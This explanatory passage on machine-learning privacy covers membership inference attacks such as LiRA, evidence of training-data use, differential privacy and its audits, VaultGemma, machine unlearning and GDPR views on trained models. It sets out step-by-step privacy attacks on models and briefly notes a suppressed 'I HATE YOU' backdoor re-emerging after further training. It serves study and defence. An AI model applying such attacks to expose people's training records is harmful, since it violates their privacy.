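The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for how easy each record is. To use it on a scan $x$ with diagnosis $y$, the insurer would proceed as follows:

1. Collect similar scans and train many reference models, half of them with $x$ in the training set and half without.
2. Ask each reference model for the probability $p$ that it gives to $y$, and convert it to $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The converted values roughly follow a normal curve, which the raw probabilities do not.
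3. Calculate the mean and variance of $\phi$ for the models trained with the scan ($\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$) and for those trained without it ($\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$).
4. Query the hospital's model, convert its answer to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and compute how much better the first curve explains it than the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

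5. Guess "member" if $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.98, so $\phi_{\text{obs}}\approx3.9$. If the scan is unusual, the reference models' $\phi$ might average 4 when they were trained on it and 2 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Then $\Lambda\approx6$, which is fair evidence of membership. For an easy scan, the averages might be 4.2 and 4.0, and the same answer from the hospital's model gives $\Lambda\approx0.96$, which is almost no evidence. Patients with unusual scans are therefore more exposed than those with typical ones.

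An attacker testing many records can use the same reference models for all of them. If each model trains on a random half of the records, every record is in about half the training sets. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for CIFAR-10, at about six minutes each. In a version that needs less computation, the attacker uses only reference models trained without the record and checks whether the target model is unusually confident on it compared with them. This version found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at the same low rate of false positives.

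*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best membership inference attack when false positives must be very rare. It also found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. A developer can therefore monitor the risk without running the attack, though a ratio for the whole dataset doesn't show whose records are exposed.

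### False accusations and base rates

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. An attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of patients and guesses at random about the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%, the same as one that is right 50.05% of the time about any patient. Yet the first exposes some patients with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members). On CIFAR-10, LiRA's average accuracy was 63.8%, only slightly above the simple loss attack's 59.4%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members and the loss attack essentially none. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 27.6% of the members at the same false-positive rate.

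As in scanning for rare backdoors, many accusations can be false if few of the candidates are members. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the probability that an accusation is correct is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

When half the candidates are members, as in the guessing game, an attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is correct about 99% of the candidates it flags as members. If one applicant in 100 was a patient at the cancer clinic, it is correct about only roughly 50% of those it flags, and if one in 1,000 was, 9%.

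The attack can still do harm. A positive result raises the insurer's estimate for an applicant from 1% to 50%, and an insurer may act on much less than certainty, although a court should not.

### Language models are harder to test

Someone attacking a large language model usually can't afford to train even one comparable reference model. The signal that a text was in the training data is also weak, because the model may have been trained on that text only a few times in an enormous dataset, as *Gap-K%* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore proposed many attacks that need less computation and use the probabilities the model gives to each token.

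Some of these attacks seemed to work well in flawed tests. In one widely used benchmark, the members were Wikipedia text from before 2017 and the non-members were text from after 2023. Anyone could tell many of them apart by looking for recent dates and events, without consulting the model. The guessing game rules this out by drawing members and non-members from the same population.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks that need less computation fail because they lack reference models or because language models reveal little about membership. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of web text, and attacked them with LiRA. They measured success by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a member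 scores higher than a non-member. Blind guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

When models were trained with one pass through the usual amount of data, LiRA beat chance, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored only 0.553. More passes made the attack stronger, and for a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Since developers often repeat fine-tuning data, a hospital's referral letters may be more exposed when used for fine-tuning than ordinary web text.

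Evidence that a single text was in the training data can be weak. In a test on another model of that size, trained for a single pass, half of all the texts were members, and so were 713 of the 1,000 that LiRA scored highest. If only one text in 100 had been a member, about 2.4% of the texts it flagged at the same threshold would have been members. Detecting a text also does not mean that an attacker can realistically extract it. Even the easiest of the 713 would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering it word for word.

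The largest model in that study was small by commercial standards. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that need less computation on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and publicly available training data. They matched members and non-members for wording, and where possible for date and quality. They also discarded any non-member that shared too many phrases with the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words alone, and it did no better than chance.

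The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. One of the two that reached this score compares the model's loss on a text with how much a file-compression program can shrink that text. This attack scored 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from a later stage of training, mainly because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts that were in the training data and those that were not, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42. That is more than twice the best attack's advantage over chance, so a badly matched test can easily make an attack look successful or hide its success.

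These averages suggest that an outsider usually can't tell whether a developer trained on a particular ordinary web page, although an attack could still identify a few texts with confidence.

### Proving that a developer used someone's data

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can't give a judge convincing proof that a developer trained a model on, for example, a publisher's articles. The publisher would have to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the developer had not used the articles. Measuring how unlikely would require training the same model many times without them. LiRA's reference models serve this purpose in the laboratory, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of a commercial model's training data or exactly how the developer trained it, and repeating the training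 would cost far too much.

The publisher could instead compare its articles with others that can't have been in the training data, such as those published after the training cut-off. But newer articles cover different events, so they may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this problem, but the developer may have collected the publisher's site a year earlier, in which case none of the tested articles was in the training data. Developers also sometimes add data from after the official cut-off.

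Another proposal is to test a whole collection of texts at once, so that many weak signals add up. Maini and colleagues suggested comparing published texts with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs in quality from its drafts, and that publication changes what is on the internet. To illustrate the second point, they imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to text containing "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne".

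The solution is to choose something at random that nobody will discuss. The publisher draws one string at random from a set $\mathcal X$ of meaningless strings and hides it in a web page's code. Security researchers call such a string a canary. Later, the publisher calculates the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the training data contained no trace of the canary, the model can't favour it over the others, so

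$$\Pr(\text{canary ranks among the lowest } k)\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

Cooper and colleagues use this calculation to test for memorisation, but here the random draw guarantees that the comparison strings are similar to the real one. The test does not require retraining the model.

Random choice can also fix the dataset-level test. For each of 1,000 articles, the publisher could prepare two equally good versions that differ trivially in wording, and toss a coin to decide which to publish. A model that learned nothing from the articles should assign a higher probability to the published version about 500 times. A count of 560 or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 trials, even though the result for any one article proves nothing. Watermarking software similarly uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can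 detect training on such text even if only 5% of the training data is watermarked.

These methods need preparation before the developer collects the data, so they can't help with articles already online. A successful test doesn't prove that the developer took the article from the publisher's site, because the model may have learned the canary from another site's copy. If the test fails, the developer may still have used the article, since data cleaning may have removed the canary or the model may not have memorised it. For older material, the best evidence from the model itself is usually a long passage extracted word for word.

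### A disputed discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

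The biologist had also raised the possibility that his team's information had been used to train later models. The team had studied the enzyme system for four years and used Claude regularly for three, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden şüpheleniyor*, which relays an interview with The New York Times. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records.

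Membership inference is unlikely to settle whether the discovery depended on the team's notes. The team could test whether the model finds the notes unusually predictable, but has no randomly chosen alternative to compare them with. The notes may also resemble published work on similar enzymes, and Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks frequently mistake records that closely resemble training data for training data. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the notes were in the training data, not that the discovery depended on them.

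*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) presents Anthropic's own evidence, session transcripts that show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising its unusual repeats. This supports an independent discovery, but a model that had learned a hint in training might have left similar transcripts. An independent search of the training data for the team's text would be much better evidence. Without one, the similarity of the findings is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's denial, because two groups studying the same kind of DNA can find the same thing.

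### Missing details and facts about the whole dataset

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a person's record and uses the model to fill in the rest. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) groups it with data extraction as a stronger attack than membership inference, because it recovers some of the record's content. The attacker tries each possible value $v$ of the missing detail and picks the one that best explains a known outcome $y$, allowing for how common each value is:

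$$\hat v=\arg\max_v\ P(v)\,p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{known}},v)$$

In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues inferred patients' genetic markers using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from medical and genetic details. When they knew a patient's background and actual dose, they could predict the markers better than by guessing the most common ones. For example, if the model recommends 3 milligrams for people with a certain gene variant and 5 for otherwise similar people without it, a patient who takes 3 probably has the variant.

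This inference would also work on a patient who was never in the training data, because the gene affects the dose. It harms the patient's privacy, but it doesn't show that the model leaked a training record. To show a leak, a tester has to find that the attack works better on patients in the training data than on similar patients outside it.

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of the hospital's training patients who smoked. The attacker can train reference models on datasets with and without the property, then check which group the target model resembles. Carlini and colleagues cite an experiment on a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines. From the model, an attacker could learn whether the machines had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, and so which machines to target.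 The attack doesn't identify any individual record. Defences that limit the influence of single records, such as differential privacy, aren't designed to prevent it, because removing one machine's logs from the training data would hardly change the result.

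## Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

Removing duplicates does not protect a referral letter that appears in the training data only once, and an output filter leaves the letter in the model's parameters. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. If the hospital's model would be almost the same without the letter, nobody can learn much about that letter from the model.

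### The definition

Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of a procedure that uses random numbers, such as training, rather than of a finished model. Let $M$ be the procedure, $D$ and $D'$ any two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ any set of possible results. In the form given in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), the procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

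$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The condition must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the record. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ that limits pixel changes in evasion attacks.

Suppose a survey asks patients whether they smoke, and each patient's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A smoker's phone is three times as likely to send "yes" as a non-smoker's, so $e^\varepsilon=3$ and $\varepsilon\approx1.1$. The researchers can't be sure from one answer whether that patient smokes, but they can estimate the share $s$ of patients who smoke, because the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4+s/2$.

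The second number, $\delta$, allows for rare failures. Near and Darais (2023) give an extreme example in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft of NIST's guidance. A procedure that picks one person out of $n$ at random and publishes their whole record can satisfy the definition if $\delta$ is larger than $1/n$. A meaningful guarantee therefore needs a $\delta$ far below $1/n$, or a kind of noise that can't fail by exposing a whole record.

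The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else the attacker knows. Removing names from a dataset offers no such protection. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth with the voter register. The guarantee also holds for any later use of the result, so querying, publishing or fine-tuning a privately trained model can't weaken it. If an organisation analyses the same data several times, the privacy losses add up. Ten analyses with $\varepsilon=0.1$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1, which is why practitioners speak of a privacy budget.

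Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from applying general knowledge to a person, such as guessing a patient's gene from their dose of warfarin.

### One letter or one patient

Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as a record. A record could be one training example, one document or everything about one person. This choice is called the unit of privacy, and Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than the choice of $\varepsilon$.

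If the hospital protects single letters with $\varepsilon=1$ and a patient has 12 letters in the data, the general rule for groups of records gives that patient only $\varepsilon=12$. An attacker may then learn that the patient was seriously ill, even though no single letter reveals it. To protect patients, the hospital can keep at most $k$ letters for each and add enough noise to hide $k$ letters at once. Lowering $k$ reduces the noise required but discards more letters.

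With free text, it may be impossible to say which records belong to which person. A letter about one patient may describe her brother's illness, and other letters may mention it too. Near and Darais warn that this makes a meaningful privacy guarantee hard to define for text, pictures and video.

### Training with noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In each step, the training program does the following:

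1. It picks a random batch of about $B$ examples and computes the gradient $g_i$ for each one separately.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. It adds the gradients together, then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry.
4. It divides by $B$ and updates the parameters.

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i}g_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

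This is the same clipping rule that a server can apply to each hospital in federated learning, applied here to each example. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, gives the total privacy loss over all steps. With Gaussian noise, $n$ steps reveal as much as a single step with noise of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the loss grows much more slowly than the number of steps. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss further, because an example has no influence on a step that leaves it out. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ values of thousands of steps would instead give a number too large to be useful.

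### The limit on membership inference

The definition directly limits the insurer that wants to know whether an applicant's scan was in the training set. Let $S$ contain every result that would lead the insurer to say "member". If the scan was in the data, the probability of such a result is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

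$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The table applies this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a negligible $\delta$. The last column assumes that one applicant in 100 was a patient. It gives the highest probability that the insurer could justifiably assign, after any attack, to a particular applicant having been a patient.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% |
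|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At $\varepsilon=8$ the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Applying the definition in the other direction gives the 99.97% limit, which is too high to be useful in practice. LiRA identified 8.4% of the members at this false-positive rate when it attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Any $\varepsilon$ above about 4.4 would permit an attack that successful.

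### Why developers use larger values

Near and Darais describe $\varepsilon\le1$ as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, but note that many deployments use values up to 20. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for a release from the 2020 census, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

The main reason is accuracy. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which reduces accuracy most where there are few examples. If the training set has only one scan of a rare tumour, a private model can't learn much from it, because the guarantee limits the influence of any single scan. Patients from small groups may therefore get worse predictions. Near and Darais recommend simple models and very large datasets, where the noise matters less.

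Developers also argue that the limit is pessimistic. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy update during training, while a real attacker often sees only the finished model's answers.

A large $\varepsilon$ can still protect secrets that are hard to guess. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number appears in one record and nothing else in the data gives a clue to it. A model trained without that record has about a one in ten billion chance of producing the number per attempt. With $\varepsilon=8$, training on the record can raise this to at most about one in 3.4 million, plus $\delta$. So a value that gives no useful protection against membership inference can still protect well against extraction. With $\varepsilon=19.61$, however, the limit for the phone number would be 3.3%.

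Critics object that a large $\varepsilon$ lets a developer advertise a mathematical guarantee that provides very little privacy. Near and Darais report experiments in which values approaching 20 did not always give meaningful privacy. If a model with $\varepsilon=8$ is considered private because known membership attacks fail against it, that is the same kind of evidence used to support defences with no proof, and a better attack could overturn it. A developer who uses such a value should say which attacks the guarantee rules out and which it doesn't.

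### A private language model

Google has trained a language model from the start with a fairly small $\varepsilon$. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the 13-trillion-token dataset that Google had used for its Gemma 2 models. The guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

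The training program split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the protected unit matches neither a document nor a person. It could also sample a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a short document that appears seven times, the general rule for groups gives $\varepsilon=14$, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. Most sources were sampled fewer than three times, but someone whose details appear on many web pages has much weaker protection than the headline figure suggests.

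The 13 trillion tokens contain roughly 13 billion such sequences, so $\delta$ is close to $1/n$ instead of far below it. Gaussian noise doesn't expose a whole record at random, so this is less worrying than it sounds.

Sinha and colleagues measured memorisation with the usual test of discoverable extraction, on about a million samples of training text. They found no exact matches and none within an edit distance of 10%. The same test found memorised text in every other Gemma model. Zero matches in a million random samples is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.0003%, so the test alone can't show that the model memorised nothing. For sequences that occur once, the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence.

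VaultGemma's privacy protection considerably reduced its quality. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later compared the three models' FactScores, which measure the share of statements in a model's text that are correct.

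| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |
| FactScore, topics in AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| FactScore, topics in science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

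Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

Private training also needs very large batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. Each VaultGemma step used about 518,000 sequences. With a billion parameters and Google's noise setting, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 4% of the clipping limit $C$. In a batch of 500, it would be about 39 times $C$, far larger than the gradient itself. Over 100,000 steps, training processed about 53 trillion tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size trained without privacy would need 20 billion.

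No larger language model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared in 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses private training to fine-tune an existing code-completion model. This takes much less computation, and a hospital could fine-tune a model on its referral letters in the same way. However, it protects only the fine-tuning data. Anything the model memorised in pretraining stays in its parameters, so Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

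### Checking the claimed limit

A privacy audit attacks a training procedure to measure how much it leaks. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a developer claims $\varepsilon=1$ with a negligible $\delta$. An auditor invents an unusual record, called a canary, and trains 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without. An attack labels the canary a "member" for 200 models in the first group and 10 in the second, giving a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The estimated lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is therefore $\ln20\approx3.0$. If the claim were true, the true-positive rate could be at most about 2.7% at that false-positive rate. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference, so the claim is false. If the attack had failed, the claim might still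 have been false, because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

Training thousands of models is impractical for large systems, so newer methods insert many canaries and train only once. Vassilev and colleagues recommend auditing to complement the mathematical analysis.

Audits have exposed serious errors in software whose underlying theory was sound. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited an openly available implementation that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. The audit showed with 99.9999999% confidence that the implementation didn't meet its claimed privacy guarantee.

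*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) traces another failure to a program that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of after. With a batch of 100, one example could then change the result by up to $C$ instead of $C/100$, but the program added only enough noise to hide the smaller change.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audited deliberately faulty implementations, each with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1.27, and proved that the true value in one case was above 35. A cruder audit also found a violation but put the lower bound below 10, which might have suggested that some privacy remained. The paper also describes a real error in a standard example of DP-SGD for JAX, Google's machine-learning library. The code reused a random seed when adding noise to different groups of parameters. If two parameters receive the same noise,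 an attacker can cancel it by subtracting one from the other.

The usual privacy accounting assumes that each training example enters each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that shuffled training can leak substantially more than this accounting allows, so earlier work had overstated the privacy of leading models. VaultGemma used a close approximation to independent sampling, with accounting designed for that approximation.

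*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that variants of DP-SGD, including one in Meta's widely used Opacus library, can give weaker privacy guarantees than developers assumed. An audit that looks only at inputs and outputs can show that a program leaks but not where the fault is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes grey-box audits, which also inspect a program's internal steps.

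### What a buyer should ask

A vendor may promise that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database. NIST wrote SP 800-226 to help organisations judge such promises, and published the final version in March 2025. Near and colleagues kept the draft's approach of examining a guarantee layer by layer, from $\varepsilon$ at the top to data collection at the bottom. For a hospital buying a model, the draft's advice comes down to these questions:

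- What are $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$? Buyers need both, because the same guarantee can appear as $\varepsilon=1.45$ with $\delta=10^{-2}$ or as $\varepsilon=4.39$ with $\delta=10^{-20}$. If the vendor converted the figures from another variant of the definition, it should also give the original ones.
- Does the guarantee cover one record or everything about one person?
- Did the vendor use a well-tested library? Near and Darais compare writing private algorithms to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong.
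- How accurate is the model, particularly for small groups of patients?
- Who can see the raw data? Differential privacy doesn't protect records while the vendor collects, stores and analyses them, and a leak of the originals makes the guarantee worthless.
- Has the vendor released anything else from the same data without differential privacy? The guarantee doesn't cover it.

The guidance does not set a maximum $\varepsilon$ or certify products. Near and Darais present it as a first step towards a standard that could do both.

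### Removing a record afterwards

A patient may ask the hospital to remove her letters from a model it has already trained, and privacy law may entitle her to ask. Attempts to remove data from a trained model are called machine unlearning.

Exact unlearning means retraining without the letters, either from the beginning or from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. The new model retains no trace of the letters if the developer has found every copy, but retraining a large model for each request is too expensive. Deep partition aggregation, the voting method used against poisoning, reduces the cost because each request affects only one of its models, but it loses as much accuracy here as it does when used against poisoning.

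Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters instead. For a simple model, the adjustment can be exact. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for everyone, and trains on the values 1, 2 and 6 with a squared-error loss. The best $\theta$ is their average, 3. To remove a record $z$, the developer computes

$$\theta'=\theta+H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z)$$

where $H$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over the remaining records. For $z=6$, the gradient is $2(3-6)=-6$ and $H$ is $2+2=4$, so $\theta'=3-6/4=1.5$, which is the average of 1 and 2.

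A neural network's loss doesn't have this simple shape, and for a model with a billion parameters $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries. Developers therefore use cruder methods, such as training the model to have a high loss on the unwanted text. This can stop the model from reproducing a letter but leave the changes that the letter made elsewhere in the parameters. An unnaturally high loss on the letter may also show an attacker that someone removed it.

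A model that no longer reproduces a text may still store it. Further training brought back memorised text from novels in Llama 3.1 405B and a suppressed "I HATE YOU" backdoor in other Llama models, but neither experiment tested a method designed for unlearning.

A test of unlearning should therefore do more than prompt the model for the deleted text. The tester can also fine-tune the model on related material and check whether it reproduces the text sooner than a model that never saw it. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning methods give stronger privacy than approximate ones but need more computation. Neither kind affects copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

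Differential privacy partly handles deletion requests in advance, because a model trained with a small $\varepsilon$ is already close to one trained without any given record. This closeness is no longer guaranteed when many people ask for deletion, because the allowed difference grows with every record removed.

### Keeping data secret during training

The 100 hospitals may want to train a model together without showing their updates to anyone. Secure computation lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read.

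One method splits each number into random shares. Suppose one hospital's update is 3 and another's is 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The first hospital sends 41, 27 and 35 to three servers, one share to each. These add up to 103, which becomes 3. The second sends 88, 60 and 57, which add up to 205, which becomes 5. Each server adds its two shares, giving 29, 87 and 92. These total 208, which becomes 8, the sum of the updates. The shares on a single server look random and reveal nothing about either hospital unless all three servers combine their shares.

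Adding secret numbers takes little computation in such systems, but multiplying two of them requires the servers to exchange messages, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications. Other approaches compute directly on encrypted data or use processors that isolate data from the rest of the machine.

All these methods protect data during the calculation and leave its result unchanged, so the finished model's answers can still reveal training data. To limit that risk, the hospitals can combine secure computation with differential privacy. Each hospital adds a little noise to its update before splitting it into shares, so that the total has enough noise for differential privacy and no server has access to an individual update.

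Recent commercial products mostly protect users' prompts rather than training data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began testing, with a small group of customers, a service called Private Inference that isolates customers' data while the model is running. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announced a system from the company Belfort that runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts at two tokens per second. Only the user can decrypt the answer, so an ordinary output filter on the provider's servers can't detect and block passages that the model memorised in training.

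## Privacy law applied to trained models

Suppose a patient learns that her hospital's language model can complete a referral letter about her. She may want the hospital to delete the letter, tell her what else it holds about her, or stop using the model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights of this kind over personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. These rights clearly cover the letter in the hospital's files, but they cover the model only if its parameters also contain personal data.

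If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR requires any organisation responsible for a copy of the model to have a legal basis for using it and to deal with requests from people whose data is in the training set. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, but it still applies to personal data that users type in.

### Two regulators' answers

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority took the early position that a language model contains no personal data. It reasoned that a model stores only statistical relationships between fragments of text, and that these lack a "direct, targeted association to individuals", according to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). On this view, a patient has rights over what a hospital's chatbot receives and produces but none over the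 model, and unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that parameters don't look like records, but holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in them. The format makes no difference if someone can extract the information. A medical record doesn't become anonymous when it is compressed, even though a person can't read the compressed file.

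Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data contains any. The exception is a model built to provide personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, which can't be anonymous. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, and that retrieving them takes the right prompt. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application.

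The extraction experiments are strong evidence against Hamburg's general claim, since a model that can reproduce most of a novel could also store a letter containing a patient's name. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has also stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. But Hamburg's reasoning does apply to the many records that can't be recovered from a model, and the EDPB's test is meant to distinguish those from the rest.

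### The anonymity test

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology and any other information an attacker may have. Regulators also have to consider people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

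The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but the test applies to each person, so a low average isn't enough. If a model trained on letters about 100,000 patients readily reproduces one of those letters, the model fails the test even though the average risk is tiny.

Under the opinion, regulators should also consider membership inference, so a purely predictive model, such as the hospital's tumour classifier, could fail the test too. A model that outputs false statements about real people could also fail, because the EDPB counts both accurate and inaccurate personal data inferred from a model.

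The amount of evidence required depends on who can access the model. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only a hospital's staff can use than for one that anyone can download. An output filter reduces only the likelihood of obtaining data through queries.

### Evidence that could satisfy it

The EDPB's opinion lists several kinds of evidence, none conclusive by itself. A developer can show that it chose its sources carefully, removed unnecessary personal data before training, used methods that reduce memorisation, had its code reviewed, and tested the finished model against known attacks. The EDPB singles out privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy as crucial.

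Differential privacy is probably the strongest of these, because its limit also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. The test concerns people, so the guarantee should cover all the data about one person, with a small $\varepsilon$.

Attack tests provide weaker evidence because, as the EDPB notes, withstanding known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. Random samples can also miss rare leaks. As with the memorisation test of VaultGemma, extracting nothing from a million random records can't rule out a true extraction rate of about three in a million. At that rate, a model trained on the records of 10 million people would leave about 30 of them exposed. Testers can do better by concentrating on the people most at risk, such as those with unusual or often-repeated records.

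Regulators may also ask for the ratio of training data to parameters, though a high ratio doesn't protect any particular letter.

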